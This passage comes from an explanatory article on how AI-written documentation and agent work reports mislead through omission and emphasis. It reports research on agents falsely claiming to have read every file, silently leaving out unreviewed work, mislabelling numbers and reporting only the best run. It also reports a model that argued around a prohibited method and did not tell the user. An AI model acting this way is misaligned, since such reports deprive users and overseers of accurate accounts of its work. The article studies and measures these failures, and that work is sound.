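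Researchers also tested whether documentation helped an agent fix real problems from public repositories. When the agent couldn't see the file it had to fix, a detailed description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When it could see the code, documentation didn't help. Of 58 problems, the agent solved 33 with only the problem report and 29 with a short description of the file added, a difference that could be due to chance. A description based only on the code seems to add little for a reader who can quickly read the code. People read code much more slowly than agents, so they may still benefit from a summary.

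Another test shows that whether an omission matters depends on the reader's task. Arman and Molybog had a model rebuild program files using only documentation. OpenWiki's documentation did worse than theirs on all three files and failed completely on two. In one of those failures, it had left out a private helper function that the file's tests needed. A guide for programmers who use the file would be right to leave the helper out, because most of them will never need it, but someone rebuilding the file does.

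### Missing details in generated comments

Comments are a much smaller kind of documentation, and reviewers can compare a generated comment directly with the one a programmer wrote. Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, did this with 415 comments on Java code from three popular projects. The comments were in a standard format called Javadoc, which programmers use to explain what a class or method does. (A method is a function that belongs to a class.)

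The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the code of one class or method at a time, without the surrounding code. Two of them then rated each generated comment against the original, or against a replacement if the original was inaccurate.

| Rating of the generated comment | All 415 | 273 methods | 142 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original or better | 58.8% | 52.0% | 71.8% |
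| Needs minor changes | 21.4% | 25.3% | 14.1% |
| Needs significant revision | 17.1% | 20.9% | 9.9% |
| Entirely incorrect | 2.7% | 1.8% | 4.2% |

Comments that needed significant revision were about six times as common as entirely incorrect ones. The paper's example of one is for a setting that controls how long a program waits before shutting down its resources. The generated comment correctly described the setting as the duration of the quiet period before shutdown. The original comment also explained that the program is guaranteed to accept a task that arrives during this period, which restarts the wait. It gave the default, two seconds, and explained how to change it.

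The generated comment could pass an accuracy check, but a programmer who relied on it wouldn't know that a steady flow of new tasks could keep postponing the shutdown. That information may not have been in the code the model received, since a method that stores a setting often doesn't show what happens when another part of the program uses it.

The percentages don't measure omission alone, because a comment could also need revision for other reasons. The ratings also relied heavily on judgement, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old now, and Guelman and colleagues expect newer models to do better, but under the same conditions those models would still lack the surrounding code. Comments were slightly better for code that was larger, more complex or had more dependencies, with correlations of at most 0.30. The researchers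 take this as a sign that models benefit from more context.

The reviewers rated 27.7% of the generated comments better than the originals. Their example is a comment on a class in Guava, Google's collection of Java tools. The original was one sentence. The model wrote a similar sentence, then added two paragraphs about compatibility between Guava versions. The reviewers gave it credit for the extra information, which some readers will want. Others will have to read past it to find out whether the class does what they need, and the rating scale has no deduction for that.

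### What technical writers object to

Fabrizio Ferri-Benedetti, a technical writer, complains more broadly in *What's wrong with AI-generated docs* (passo.uno, 2025) that generated documentation suffers from "READMEtitis", meaning that it reads like a hurried README from an abandoned project. Most of what he lists under this name is bad style, such as clichés and an overly informal tone, which an editor could fix without changing what the reader learns.

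His other points bear more directly on emphasis. He argues that "deciding what not to include is as important as deciding what to document", and that a collection of facts won't guide anyone through a product. He also describes "product truth", which comes from support tickets, customer feedback and the experience of developing the product. Without it, he says, documentation lacks the caveats and special cases readers need, including what they can't or shouldn't do.

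Ferri-Benedetti believes that a model can't possibly know product truth. That seems too strong, since support tickets and customer feedback are mostly text, and a company could give them to a model. His claim is more convincing for knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as a developer's suspicion that a feature will break under heavy use. It also applies fairly well to a generator that has only a repository. He accepts that models can be useful for tasks where the source is clear and concise, such as reference pages for a programming interface.

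He was angrier by November, when Google introduced a generator called Code Wiki with the slogan "Stop documenting." *Code wikis are documentation theater as a service* (passo.uno, 2025) describes such tools as a way for companies to look as if they have documentation. He tried them on one of his own projects, and the output impressed him for about ten seconds. His evidence is mostly that experience and other people's complaints, so it can't show how often the pages are bad. He still concedes that the tools help people explore poorly documented code and get a sense of how the parts fit together.

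### What users find them good for

That concession is close to what satisfied users report. The maintainer who found false statements in DeepWiki's description of misnamed code still regularly sends volunteers to it, because the projects are hard to understand without help. A developer at a company that automates web browsers said it played a major part in redesigning a large codebase. Another user found too much depth on trivial details and too little on some important ones, but called it a good summary of the project overall.

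One user described a more careful check in the forum thread *What do you think about DeepWiki for ParaView?* ParaView is a program for visualizing scientific data. The user asked DeepWiki how to build a custom application with ParaView, which they already knew something about. The short answer was good. It identified the right command, separated the required settings from the optional ones, and supported its claims with ParaView's code.

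The longer answer was less useful because it contained far more code than necessary. As with LibreOffice, the repository contained better information, but DeepWiki had missed the folder of examples that showed a shorter way to do the same thing.

Another user, who was much more critical, replied that the DeepWiki pages were slop that mixed correct and incorrect information. They also noticed that the pages linked to ParaView's GitHub copy, although the project is developed on GitLab. The first user guessed that somebody had given DeepWiki the GitHub copy. Even if all the code in a copy is correct, a volunteer who follows the link will arrive at the wrong place to contribute.

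AI-generated pages are probably safest for readers who will look at the code next. If a page gives a minor component too much space, a programmer who opens the files may notice. Someone who only wants to install or upgrade the program will usually act on the page without checking the code, so nothing corrects the mistake before it does harm.

The ParaView critic worried most that people would stop reading the official documentation. Its readers notice missing information and inconsistencies, and some fix what they find. If they read generated pages instead, they will add fewer of the missing facts to the repository, and the next generated version will have no better source.

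## What agents leave out of reports on their own work

Someone who doubts a generated page about a program can check it against the program's files. It is harder to check a *work report*, an AI agent's account of what it did and found on a task. The source for such a report is a log of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results. A log can be very long, and people often give a job to an agent because they don't want to follow every step, so they read the report and never open the log.

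A work report is also unusual because the writer is describing its own work to someone who will judge it. This creates a conflict of interest, as it would for a builder inspecting their own house. Training could make this worse if it rewarded agents for reports that make the work sound finished.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check all fifty code changes in the new version of the backup tool for anything that could harm users. The agent reads only thirty, and the change that deletes old backups is not one of them. If the agent reports that it read all fifty and found no risks, that is false. But it could also report that it reviewed the changes to the theme, file search and progress bar and found no risks there. That would be true, but the user still wouldn't know that twenty changes went unread. Checking each statement against the log would reveal the false claim in the first report but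 not the omission in the second.

### How OverclaimBench finds unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test that measures these two faults separately. Agents had to review a large set of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
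|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full payment-card numbers |
| Review the settings of a company's infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 | A command checks permission only for the first account |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
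| Plan a software team's next few weeks | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while it fails |

Eight of the twelve models were commercial and ran in their own companies' command-line tools. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Every set of files was small enough for the commercial models to take in at once, so a lack of space can't explain why they left files unread.

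To work out what an agent had read, Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line that appeared in none of the task's other files. Listing the file's name wasn't enough. They also counted what was read by *subagents*, which are agents that do part of the job under the first agent's direction.

This test is generous because it credits an agent with a whole file once the agent has seen one line of it. Even so, agents saw none of at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and they read every unique line in only 19.3%.

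For each incomplete review, an LLM judge compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and chose one of three labels. An *explicit overclaim* is a false claim to have read everything. An *omission* makes no such claim but doesn't mention that the review was incomplete, and an *admission* discloses it. The labels don't depend on what the agent intended.

A sensible reviewer doesn't always read every file, but the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. An agent that skipped files without saying so therefore left out something the user had requested.

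### False claims and silent gaps

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 52.8% came with an explicit overclaim and 27.5% with an omission. Agents admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6%. The table shows how much some of the models differed.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
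| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Claude Opus 5 either disclosed the gap or made a false claim, while Grok-4.6 mostly didn't mention the gap. A checker that looks only for false statements would flag all 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports but only 8 of Grok's 62, and would rank Grok as the most honest of the twelve models. If omissions also count, Opus 5 ranks first and Grok fifth.

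The most extreme false claim came from Claude Sonnet 5, which opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. In the release check, Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them, including the one that contained the only defect it missed.

GPT-5.6-terra's report on the same task is a better example of how accurate statements can mislead. The agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and gave exact counts of the other parts of the program it had traced. Smyth and colleagues point out that every number in that statement is true. But an agent can compile a file (turn it into a form that a computer can run) without reading it, and terra had not opened 85 of the 221. Most readers would assume from "all 221" that it had opened every one. Like paltering, the statement gives a false impression through true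 facts, although there is no evidence that the model meant to mislead anyone.

An agent that hasn't finished a review can still write a report that shows the reader where to look next. In one run of the proof task, Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

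The split between false claims and silence is a little less certain than the total. The researchers had the judge label every incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of its disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only implied it. The overall percentages hardly changed.

The rates also shouldn't be applied to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, and made them demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude.

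### What happens when agents delegate the reading

If agents claim too much because they have read too little, getting them to read more should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with 1,200 further runs, requiring six of the models to use subagents in some runs and prohibiting subagents in the others.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
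| Claimed full coverage, among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Left the gap out, among incomplete reviews | 20.2% | 43.5% |
| Admitted the gap, among incomplete reviews | 19.3% | 6.2% |

Users were better off overall, since the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, false claims became less common while failure to mention the skipped work more than doubled. A team that tracked only false statements would see an improvement and miss the increase in omissions. Agents may have left out more because they knew less about what their subagents skipped than about what they skipped themselves, though the experiment didn't test this.

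### The defects that readers never hear about

Unread files matter only if they contain something the reader needs. Smyth and colleagues therefore compared how often agents missed the planted defects.

| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
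| Left files untouched and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, but only 1.8% of the time otherwise. The unread lines therefore explain most of the difference, and the false claim itself presumably didn't cause it.

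The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs were on the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. A candid report therefore doesn't mean the review was thorough. But the reader at least knows the review is unfinished and won't take the lack of warnings as evidence that the work is sound.

Even among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. The judge's labels don't count this as a gap.

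Agents can also leave a defect out of a report after reading the text that contains it. Smyth and colleagues gave models a single flawed proof and asked for the usual sign-off. The models that approved it described the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. They also wrote that every step in the file had a justification, although only the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the models recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

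### Reports to real developers

OverclaimBench used invented tasks, but *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real ones from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. The paper defines an *unfaithful* report as one that contains a false or unsupported claim about what the agent did or achieved.

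In a sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one such claim, and 57 had three or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels. The programmers all worked in public repositories and had agreed to have their sessions logged, so companies with stricter procedures could get different results.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one.

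| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed silent audio on one component without a test that could single it out |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, when the health check was for the previous version |

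Most of these reports described some real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had combined the changes correctly, and they had passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it runs in. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a better report in that case would give the result of the limited test and add that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". The original report wrongly presented a narrow result as a broad one. But if the agent had reported only the successful 19-millisecond test, every word would have been true, and many users would still have concluded that the plugin worked. The study would not have counted that report as unfaithful, so its 37.24% covers only false and unsupported claims, and nobody knows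 how many of the other reports left out something important.

Correcting an unfaithful report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures include finishing or repairing the work itself, so they overstate the extra effort caused by the bad report alone. But they exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and they cover only problems that somebody noticed.

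Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some of the dissatisfaction was probably about software that didn't work.

### What FaithDetector can and cannot find

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a whole work report against the log of everything that happened before it. It picks out the claims that the log could confirm or contradict, checks each one, and labels it faithful or unfaithful with a reason. The four categories direct it to common problems, such as a test that covered less than the agent claimed. FaithDetector doesn't see what the user wrote after the report, since a complaint would reveal the answer.

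The researchers compared it with the same model given the same material and a simple request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines recall and precision into one number, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the list actually had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the simple request missed. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms, such as when it required proof that a standard installation command had created the file it always creates.

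These are good results, although the researchers warn that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors. A larger limitation is that FaithDetector starts from the claims in the report, so it has nothing to check when the agent leaves something out. It could have caught Sonnet 5's claim to have read 240 proofs, but it probably would not have flagged terra's statement that it had compiled 221 files, which was true.

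Yang and colleagues recognize that an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to say less. In one of their cases, an agent reported that it had added an explanatory label in seven places, but one of the seven didn't have it. The agent could fix the report by naming the exception or by withdrawing the whole claim. Both would remove the false statement, but withdrawing the claim would also hide six successful changes. The researchers propose testing evaluation methods on three reports about identical work, one overstated, one faithful and one too cautious, to see whether the scores distinguish them.

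### Real numbers with the wrong labels

Agents now also write research papers about experiments they have run. *Into the Unknown*, a recent benchmark, asked nine agents to write follow-up papers to fifteen scientific studies. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed its integrity check. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agents had invented their results.

The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each one in the agent's files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 had proper support and 53 didn't. Only 6 of those 53 were missing from the files, and the other 47 were real values that belonged to something else. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this second kind.

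For example, one paper gave 0.9992 as the score of its new method, but that was the score of the older method used for comparison. Another reported a single run's result as the average of three runs. A third gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing work, but that was the duration of one step in seconds.

These statements are false because the files don't support the number under the label the paper gives it. But a simple checker would miss most of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested one that accepts any number found anywhere in the files, and it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

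Their own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around the matching entry in the files:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper, and $E$ is the set of words that identify the entry in the files. The score $s$ is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no words. The number has to score at least 0.12. It also has to beat up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered values that the checker scores the same way, so that a chance match isn't enough.

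One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files had 0.87487 under a name that included "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't approve it.

Of the 85 numbers the checker approved, 78 were properly supported. But it approved only about a quarter of all numbers, and more than half of those it didn't approve were also supported. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 approved far more of the supported numbers, but it also approved 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker.

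### Reporting only the best run

A paper can label every number correctly and still mislead readers about which results the agent left out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Owen called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs showed they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

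The best of several runs looks better than a typical one even if nothing has improved. If ten runs differ only by chance and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A reader who sees only the best score will attribute to the method a gain that was mostly luck.

A checker that traces numbers to their source can't solve this problem, because the winning score did come from the run that the agent names. The reader needs to know how many other runs there were and how they turned out. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found selective reporting in 5% of the cases where it checked for it, compared with 52% for mismatches between a paper and its code. Selective reporting may have been rare in those papers, or it may be harder for a judge to detect.

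### What developers measure themselves

AI companies test for some of these faults before they release a model and publish the results in a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a substantial improvement in disclosing "bad or lazy behavior", and no decline compared with recent models on the company's other measures of misleading users.

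OverclaimBench partly fits this finding, since Opus 5 admitted gaps more often than any other model and never left one out silently. But it also claimed full coverage in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues didn't test the older Opus models, so their results can't confirm that Opus 5 improved on them.

The card also describes behaviour that doesn't fit the good scores. Anthropic found a surprising number of training transcripts in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, and early users complained of unsupported claims and unfinished work. At least once during internal use, a nearly final version fetched a web page using a method its instructions prohibited. It mentioned the rule in its private reasoning but argued around it, and it didn't tell the user.

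Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found no claims that misrepresented the findings it checked, but it found that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents. Early measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass those agents' claims on to users without verifying them. Mythos 5 also judged that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later took them back.

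The draft therefore had the fault the company was testing its model for, because its statements were accurate but it left out something important. Anthropic revised the draft and published the review. Mythos 5 could find the gap because it could compare the draft with internal records, which most readers of a report don't have.

Coverage of two earlier models also reports progress on omissions. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) quotes the company as finding "large reductions in the rate of important omissions" compared with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists dramatic reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Both are second-hand accounts of the developer's tests of its own models, and neither gives a rate that can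 be compared with OverclaimBench.

Developers also look for false claims of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems found in coding sessions. These measures are useful, but a model could do well on them by saying less about its work.

After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to reduce such claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench and did not mention the gap in another 45.2%. There are no results for earlier OpenAI models on the same tasks, so the GPT-5.6 models might have done even worse without the training.

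Independent evidence on whether newer models are better is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of real coding sessions, in which inaccurate reports made up a growing share of agents' misbehaviour. That could mean such reports became more common, or only that other problems became rarer.

*Into the Unknown* reports that, on average, Opus 4.8 passed 65.3% of the integrity criteria, Opus 5 passed 59.5%, and the newer Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on Opus 5.5's papers, it approved only 14% of the numbers, about the same share as for much weaker agents and far below the 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The checker misses many supported numbers, so the true share of supported numbers in Opus 5.5's papers is probably well above 14%.

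The researchers suggest that the judge looked at only a few headline numbers in each paper, and that Opus 5.5 reported those correctly but was less careful with the rest. They haven't labelled enough of Opus 5.5's numbers by hand to test this hypothesis.

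## Why correctness checks and careful readers miss it

A team that publishes AI-written release notes usually has some way to catch errors, such as a program that compares the text with the code or a colleague who reads it first. Both can work well and still let through a note that leads somebody to lose three years of backups. The programs miss misleading emphasis because of how they calculate their scores. It is harder to explain why careful readers miss it, and the best evidence about them comes from medicine.

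### How claim-by-claim checking works

Many checkers split a text into atomic claims, compare each with a trusted source and report the share that the source supports. The best known is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measured the accuracy of short biographies written by language models. It checks claims rather than sentences because a sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic claims on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

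The score for a single text is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} s(a)$$

Here $y$ is the text, $A_y$ is the set of atomic claims in it, and $s(a)$ is 1 if the source supports claim $a$ and 0 otherwise. A model's overall FActScore is its average score over all the prompts it answered.

When people checked the biographies against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, the best of which came within two percentage points of the human scores. Unsupported claims were so common that it made sense to look for them first.

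The code is the trusted source for the backup tool's release note, and it supports all ten of the note's claims, so the note scores 100%. A real checker would probably split the 38 words about the colour theme into several claims, but those are also true, so the score would be the same.

### What the score leaves out

The table shows how the score changes when an editor revises the note. A full account of the deletion adds the three claims about it that the original leaves out.

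| Version of the release note | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Retention line moved to the top | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Retention line removed | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Full account of the deletion at the top | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Full account at the top, but one menu language is wrong | 12 of 13 | 92% |

Someone with old backups is far better off with the note that warns them about retention but gets a menu language wrong than with the one that never mentions retention. Yet the checker gives the note with the warning the lowest score in the table.

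The order of claims doesn't affect the result because the formula adds them up as an unordered set. When the checker splits the text into claims, it discards the headings, the length and most of the wording. For example, "retention defaults adjusted to 30 days" becomes a plain statement about a number.

FActScore also assumes that every claim is equally important, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps that assumption. It might seem that giving important claims more weight would solve the problem. With a weight $w_a$ for each claim, the score becomes

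$$f_w(y) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_y} w_a\, s(a)}{\sum_{a \in A_y} w_a}$$

If every claim is true, every $s(a)$ is 1, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the score is still 100% whatever the weights are.

A warning missing from the text lowers the score only if someone adds it to the list of claims. The answerability score from the salience experiment is almost the same fraction as FActScore, but its claims come from a reference answer, which is why the retention line scored only 0.25. The next section covers measures that detect omissions this way.

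FActScore can even reward leaving out uncertain claims. Suppose nine of a model's claims are certain to be correct, and a tenth, that the new limit applies to existing backups, has an 80% chance of being correct. Including the tenth claim gives an expected score of 9.8 out of 10, or 98%, while omitting it gives 100%. A cautious writer would investigate or tell users that their old backups might be at risk, but a model optimized only for its score would omit the claim.

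Min and colleagues state that FActScore measures precision but not recall, so it doesn't penalize a model for stating fewer facts. They recommend reporting the number of facts alongside the score, and warn that the metric may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception.

Their example of a missing fact is a biography of Mary I of England. It states that she was queen from 1553 and that she lost her place in the line of succession after her father annulled his marriage to her mother, but it never explains how she regained her place. Every sentence can be accurate even though this important part of the story is missing. An attentive reader would at least notice the gap, because the first sentence says that Mary became queen. The release note gives readers no sign that there is a deletion to ask about.

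### Names, links and code samples

Some checks made for software documentation test even less than FActScore does. Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025), in *DocAgent*, present a system from Meta that writes documentation for Python code, along with ways to evaluate the results. They measure truthfulness with the *Existence Ratio*. A language model picks out every component of the repository that the documentation mentions, and a program looks each one up in the dependency graph:

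$$\text{Existence Ratio} = \frac{\text{mentioned components that exist}}{\text{all mentioned components}}$$

DocAgent scored 95.74% with GPT-4o mini, while the same model scored 61.10% when given only the code it had to document. These percentages don't match the counts published with them, so they may be off. The score is still useful for catching references to functions that a model made up.

But the Existence Ratio tests only whether the components named in a comment exist. Suppose the backup tool has a function called "remove_expired", and a generated comment states that it moves old backups to an archive. The function exists, so the comment scores 100%, even though the function deletes the backups. A comment that doesn't mention the function loses no points for the omission. The release note names no components, so its ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero).

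DocAgent's evaluation also scores completeness, as the share of standard sections that are present. If a function takes inputs and can raise errors, for example, the checker looks for a section on each. It checks that a description exists, but not whether the description mentions permanent deletion.

A third score, for helpfulness, is more likely to catch the omission. An LLM judge assigns it, with instructions to look for things like purpose, edge cases and limits on what users can enter. With GPT-4o mini, DocAgent's summaries scored 4.32 out of 5, but its descriptions of parameters, the values that users or other code can set, scored 2.71. The backup tool's retention limit would be one of those parameters. But a judge given only the code may have as little information about the users as the generator had.

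Links to the source are another common safeguard. Suppose the retention line in the release note links to the line of code that sets the limit to 30 days. A careful reader follows the link, sees the number 30 and feels reassured. The instruction to delete older backups could be in another file. Following the note's other links wouldn't help either, because the note has no link for a statement it leaves out.

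A citation also doesn't guarantee that a statement is correct. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Macedo and Costa (2026) describe a more ambitious kind of tracing in *Reversa*. Their tool, also called Reversa, writes specifications of old software for coding agents. It is meant to connect every relevant claim to evidence in the old system, and it separates confirmed claims from inferred ones and lists gaps for a person to fill. In a trial on software for a cash machine, it produced 517 claims and listed 10 gaps. Macedo and Costa hadn't finished validating the new version, so the trial doesn't show how well the specifications worked.

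Listing gaps is better than providing only links, because it shows readers that something is missing. But a system can list only the gaps it detects. If it treated the retention limit as an ordinary setting, it would have no reason to check whether users had backups older than 30 days.

Some projects also run the code samples in their documentation automatically, which catches commands that no longer work. In the new version of the backup tool, a sample that makes a backup would run without errors. The test would probably start on a clean machine with no old backups to delete, so it wouldn't alert anyone to the new limit.

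Standard checks can also miss framing, the way a choice of words guides readers' interpretation of the same facts. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), which examined news summaries by 27 models, describes shifts in framing as largely invisible to standard measures of summary quality. It found elevated framing even in summaries about science and public health, where readers would expect neutral language.

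### True events in a false order

These examples show that checkers could miss misleading emphasis, but a related weakness can also be tested directly. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from stories that mislead through the order of events. In a shortened version of the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and then she goes out with John. A text that puts the violence last suggests that Mike attacked her because she had gone out with John.

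The benchmark has 1,303 sets of texts based on television scripts and books. Each set has a correct summary of the original and four false versions. To make the false versions, GPT-4o mini split the summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth new story in the shuffled order. The share of event pairs in the wrong order ranges from 5–15% in the version that is hardest to detect to 80–90% in the easiest. Two people checked 200 of the false stories and found that, at every difficulty level, at least 94% met each requirement: the meaning had changed, the events themselves had not, and the text read smoothly.

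Zheng and colleagues used *AUC-ROC* to measure how well each checker separated correct stories from false ones. It is the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen correct story a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A checker that always scores the correct story higher gets 100, and one that guesses gets 50.

| Checker | Easiest false stories | Hardest false stories | Average |
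|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, which reads the whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, because it gave high scores to both kinds of story. Splitting the text into atomic claims had removed the information it needed. GPT-4o mini, the model FActScore ran on here, scored nearly 14 points higher when it read the whole text than when it checked atomic claims, so a weak model alone doesn't explain the failure.

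DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to put that information back. It separates events from *descriptive facts*, such as an octopus having three hearts, which are true in any order. Then it calculates

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

$S_E$ is the share of events that the source supports, and $S_D$ is the same share for descriptive facts. $S_{EO}$ measures how well the order of the supported events matches the source, and $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events.

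The story about Amy has three events, which make three pairs. Moving the violence from first to last reverses two of them, so $S_{EO}$ is one third. Every event is true and there are no descriptive facts, so the false story scores 33% on DoveScore but 100% on FActScore.

DoveScore's average was almost 15 points above FActScore's, but only about one point above GPT-4o mini's when that model read the whole text. On the hardest stories, DoveScore was slightly below GPT-4o mini. A score of 65 is still much closer to guessing than to a perfect result.

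This test used older checkers, including GPT-4o mini from July 2024, and current models may be much better at noticing a changed sequence. But splitting a text into separate claims would still remove its order, whichever model checked them.

A larger limitation is that MontageLie tests order in time, while the order of items in a release note suggests importance. DoveScore would probably treat the note's ten claims as descriptive facts and so give them 100% in any order. If it treated them as events instead, it would compare their order with the source's, so an editor who moved the deletion to the top could lose points.

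### What favourable reporting does to doctors

A person reads the whole text and might notice when the emphasis is wrong. Medical researchers have studied how well readers do this because paper abstracts often make disappointing results look good, which researchers call *spin*. For example, an abstract might emphasize a less important measurement after the treatment failed on the one the trial was designed to test.

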